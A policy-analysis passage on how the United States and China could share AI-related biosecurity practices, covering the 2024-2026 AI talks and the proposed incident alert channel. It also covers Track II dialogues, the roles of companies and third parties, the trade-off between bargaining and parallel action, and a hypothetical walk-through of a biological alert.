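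Political leaders also need to be able to defend the work in public. The nuclear exchanges had few visible results by 1999, and American officials later refused to call them beneficial, even though they had given the United States a rare view of China's weapons programme. Officials could not easily cite that benefit, because Chinese hosts would have stopped inviting Americans whose main achievement was gathering intelligence. Figures on DNA screening would be easier to defend because both sides could publish them.

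Working with civilian institutes protected some nuclear cooperation from the dispute over weapons. Civilian and military work will be harder to separate in biology, because Chinese military medical institutes study epidemics and develop vaccines, and the US Defense Department funds research on natural diseases. American and Chinese officials can start with DNA suppliers and public-health agencies, but in both countries some of the people who know most about dangerous pathogens work for the military.

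## Who could do the sharing, and through which channels

Governments, independent experts, companies and international organisations can all help the United States and China share biosecurity practices. Any of them could pass on a blank incident form. But a warning about a suspect has to reach police who can act on it, and the DNA sequences that Microsoft's team withheld have to go through somebody who can vet the recipients.

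| Channel | What it can carry | Who can stop it | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Urgent alerts, warnings about suspects, official rules | Either president, at any time | Officials pass material to intelligence services or the press |
| Track II experts | Outlines of methods, lessons from experience, draft standards | Funders, universities, and governments that refuse visas or permission to travel | Participants report to their own governments |
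| Companies | Thresholds, types of weakness, practical advice on safeguards | Executives, lawyers and export officials | A competitor copies what it learns |
| Third parties such as WHO or IBBIS | Outbreak reports, screening software, sensitive data under managed access | Member states, donors and the host country | Hackers break in, or an approved user misuses the data |

### The government talks, 2024 to 2026

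American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In separate accounts published afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The officials announced no joint work and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a reason to attend even if it never shares any biosecurity practices, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

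The alert channel came out of a meeting in New York on 20 September between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week, and this time the two governments published almost the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The main difference is the White House's use of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording,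 according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept "AI" in its own text. The name could matter for biology if somebody took it literally, because it would not cover a small model that designs proteins.

The two leaders also described the purpose differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

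Bessent went further on 10 November, saying that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the planned talks did not list testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent did not specify whether "best practices" meant the general design of an evaluation programme, which is safe to share, or the elicitation methods that both countries should keep to themselves.

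Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, reported by Global Times, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. That account sets no particular limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither account shows that officials exchanged any testing practices in Shenzhen.

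The AI passages that the two governments published in September do not mention biology, and neither does the AI portion of China's account of Shenzhen. The closest thing to an official mention is a remark by Bessent on 21 September. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* paraphrases him as naming the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors among the threats for which the two sides would write protocols. But *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him directly on the same day, listing "uncontrollable agents", non-state actors and "cyber non-state actors". American officials may well intend to raise biology, but neither government has publicly committed to discussing it in this dialogue.

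The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration expresses particular concern about the risks of advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. American negotiators who want biology on the agenda could start from that wording, since China has already accepted it.

By early December neither government appeared to have published rules for the alert channel. Military contacts were further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November. But relations were getting worse in other ways. On 30 November American agencies warned US companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused the agencies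 of "smearing" the country, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The talks have two weaknesses as a channel for biosecurity. Bessent and He are economic officials who also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily delay a discussion of pathogens. The Trump administration is also divided over how far to restrict chip sales. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". She thinks a scandal about Nvidia chips that allegedly ended up in China has probably made such talks less likely (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

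### What the experts' dialogues have produced

Track II dialogues have gone further on biology than the governments have. The NTI–CACDA meeting in Beijing in November 2025 dealt only with biology and produced a joint statement of seven priorities. CACDA is formally non-governmental but has close ties to China's foreign ministry, so Chinese diplomats very probably knew what its members were endorsing. An American official who wants to propose mandatory DNA screening can begin with the statement's wording, which well-connected Chinese experts have already accepted. There is no public sign that either government has adopted the statement.

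The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. They have published papers by participants from both countries and a joint glossary of AI terms. Their February 2026 meeting in Munich contributed to the Chinese essay collection on misuse by non-state actors. The glossary is useful because an alert about an "agent" or a "safeguard" does little good if the reader understands the word differently.

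The dialogue's participants had discussed limits on AI in nuclear command systems for several years before Biden and Xi promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Nobody can show that these discussions led to the promise, since officials in both countries could have thought of it themselves. But the experts had at least tested the idea with each other before either president had to risk a public refusal.

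Scientists have also met without a think tank's political agenda. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others proposed "red lines" for AI, including one that no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological Weapons Convention. This red line is much more specific than anything the two governments have agreed to on AI and biology.

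Track II dialogues are useful for working out practices but unreliable in an emergency, because even experts on good terms can do little once a subject becomes politically sensitive. Starting in 2015, American and Chinese science academies held workshops on emerging infections and laboratory safety, which brought together people from high-security laboratories in both countries. These contacts seem to have given Americans little extra information when COVID-19 appeared, because Chinese scientists needed official permission to discuss it.

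Participants should also assume that both governments will hear whatever they say. This does no harm if they are discussing a refusal policy, but treating a private meeting as a secure place to discuss test questions would be a serious mistake.

### Companies and third parties

AI companies know more than anyone else about how safeguards work in practice, and some have already talked to Chinese experts. In 2023 people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held private meetings with Chinese specialists in Geneva, which the Financial Times later revealed. In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.AI, joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. Britain and South Korea organised the commitments, which didn't require any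 company to show its models to a rival.

The same companies would find it harder to work together now because of the dispute over copied models and the risk of another order like the one that cut off foreign users in June 2026. A lawyer at an American company would probably approve a conversation about published thresholds but would want to read anything more detailed first. Companies also have less reason than governments to stop an attack, because they bear only part of the damage, so officials can't leave it entirely to them to choose the subjects.

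Third parties such as IBBIS can help when neither country wants the other to hold the material. WHO can collect outbreak reports from everyone, although the American withdrawal has weakened it as a link between the two countries. Police could warn each other about a suspect through Interpol, to which both countries belong. But human rights groups accuse China of using Interpol's notices to pursue dissidents, so American officials would hesitate to send a suspect's name through it.

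The two governments also disagree about how much authority an international body should have. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reports. A small organisation that stores data or tests software but doesn't write rules has the best chance of being acceptable to both.

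### Parallel action or a bargain

Sheehan recommends parallel action, in which each country adopts the measures it would want anyway. In a bargain, by contrast, each country does something it would otherwise avoid in return for a concession. For example, American negotiators could offer lower tariffs if China restricted the most dangerous open-weight models.

The right approach depends mostly on the cost of the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a DNA-screening rule costs the country that adopts it 3 units a year and reduces expected harm from outbreaks by 4 units in each country. Either country gains 1 unit by adopting the rule alone, so neither needs a promise from the other.

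Suppose that a rule against releasing certain model weights brings the same reduction but costs 6 units a year, because companies lose customers. A country that adopts it alone gains 4 units a year, for a net loss of 2. If both countries adopt it, each also gains 4 units from the other's rule, for a net gain of 2. Countries acting in parallel would never adopt this rule, though both would be better off with it. This is the best argument for bargaining, and it applies to real proposals, because almost all leading Chinese models are open.

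A bargain also gives each side a reason to cheat. A country that only pretends to follow the expensive rule still gains 4 units a year from the other's compliance, without the expense of complying itself. Over ten years, an honest country gains 20 units. A cheat gains more than that if it can hide the violation for over five years, even if the other side then abandons the deal for good. The agreement's value therefore depends on how well each side can check the other's compliance.

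Some measures are easy to check. Anyone can read a law, and American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model to see whether its developer followed a rule on weights. Checking DNA suppliers is harder. An American agency that secretly placed dangerous-looking orders with Chinese companies could be mistaken for a smuggler, so both governments would have to agree on the tests or let IBBIS run them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company tested a closed model properly before release. A failure to send an alert may stay hidden for years, or permanently if the plot never leads to an attack.

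The agreement on military AI has the same problem. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement may still be worthwhile if each military wants human control for its own reasons, but then the two countries would be acting separately and announcing it together.

Bargains are also easier to reopen, as the cooperation on fentanyl showed. A biosecurity measure that China adopted in return for lower tariffs would be at risk whenever the tariffs changed.

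American specialists mostly have modest expectations of the government talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Such parallel action suits nearly all the low-risk practices, including thresholds, refusal policies and DNA screening.

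A few easy promises need both governments. An alert channel is useless if only one government answers it, and a promise to keep it open during a dispute has little value unless both make it. They could make such promises without trading them for concessions on chips or tariffs. The governments could sensibly start with these promises and with parallel measures, and leave restrictions on open weights until someone has worked out how to check more than the releases themselves.

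### How an alert would reach the other capital

Neither government has said how the alert channel would handle biology, so an invented case is the easiest way to see what they still have to decide. Suppose an American company discovers that its chatbot has spent several weeks helping a customer with a project on a dangerous virus. The customer's account gives a false address, and the conversations mention an order with a DNA supplier in China. The alert would have to pass through six steps:

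1. The company's filters flag the account, and its staff read the conversations and suspend the customer.
2. The company reports the case to the US government.
3. American officials judge whether the danger is real and whether China needs to know.
4. They write a message that leaves out the dangerous details.
5. A Chinese office receives it and finds the people who can act on it.
6. Chinese officials investigate and tell the Americans what they found.

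The alert could easily fail at the second step. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a law, but companies report to a state office that plays no part in diplomacy with Beijing. Bessent wants AI developers to be liable for what their systems do, which is reasonable, but a company that fears a lawsuit may also have its lawyers study a case for a week before reporting it. Congress could reduce the delay by protecting companies that report quickly and in good faith.

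If the customer had used an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI company would have noticed, and the DNA supplier might have been the first to see a sign of trouble. Any biological alert system therefore has to take reports from DNA suppliers as well as AI companies.

Officials need a threshold for deciding whether to tell China, but the governments haven't defined one. Specialists mostly suggest triggers from computer security. VOA reports that Triolo expects alerts when an AI agent breaks into websites or other systems, and that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them after serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The customer in this example hasn't broken into any system or hurt anyone, so officials using either trigger would not alert China until it was too late to prevent harm.

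The threshold for a biological alert should therefore depend on the danger, before any harm occurs, but it can't be very low. Suppose a false alert does 1 unit of harm, through wasted police time and possible injustice to an innocent scientist, while silence about a real plot does 50. Sending an alert then makes sense whenever the chance of a real plot is above about 2%. But only about one in fifty of the alerts that barely passed this mark would be real, and if officials sent them all, the Chinese staff would soon stop responding quickly. Two grades of message would solve much of this problem. Americans could send a routine inquiry when a pattern looks odd, and an urgent alert when somebody seems to be obtaining dangerous material. The order in this example would probably justify an urgent alert.

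EconoTimes notes that public statements also do not say who would run the channel. In the United States, the Treasury negotiated it, CAISI has expertise in the models, the FBI investigates suspects and the CDC has expertise in disease. China divides similar responsibilities among its internet regulator, police and health authorities. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. For biological cases, those staff would also need a biologist on call and a contact who can reach a DNA supplier the same evening. The single national office that INHR proposes would fit this role well.

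The staff would have to answer at inconvenient times, since 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco in winter is 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. A telephone line alone also doesn't guarantee an answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. The two governments should at least agree that somebody will acknowledge every biological alert, whatever else is going on.

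The content of the message is easier to settle in advance. Chinese officials need to know the supplier, the date of the order, the broad class of material and how confident the Americans are. They do not need the chatbot's answers, which could teach a reader what the customer learned. Whether to include the customer's name is harder to decide. Police may be unable to find the person without it, but American officials might reasonably share the order details first and give the name only if the supplier can't identify the buyer.

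Both sides also need to know what an alert means. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. A biological alert is more likely to be mistaken for an accusation. Chinese officials who read that a dangerous order went to a Chinese supplier might think Washington was preparing to blame China for an outbreak. It would help a little if alerts included a standard sentence saying that they are not an accusation against the receiving government or an admission of fault by the sender.

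The governments have not said what should happen next. A workable rule might require the receiving side to acknowledge the alert within an hour, name an official responsible for the case within a day, and report after a week whether the danger is over. Chinese police could keep their methods secret and still say they had found and stopped the order. If material had already reached the buyer, health agencies in both countries would need to know at once so they could watch for unusual illness.

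Officials could test these arrangements before a real case by sending each other invented alerts a few times a year. The exercises would reveal no secrets and would soon show whether anyone in the other capital responds on weekends.
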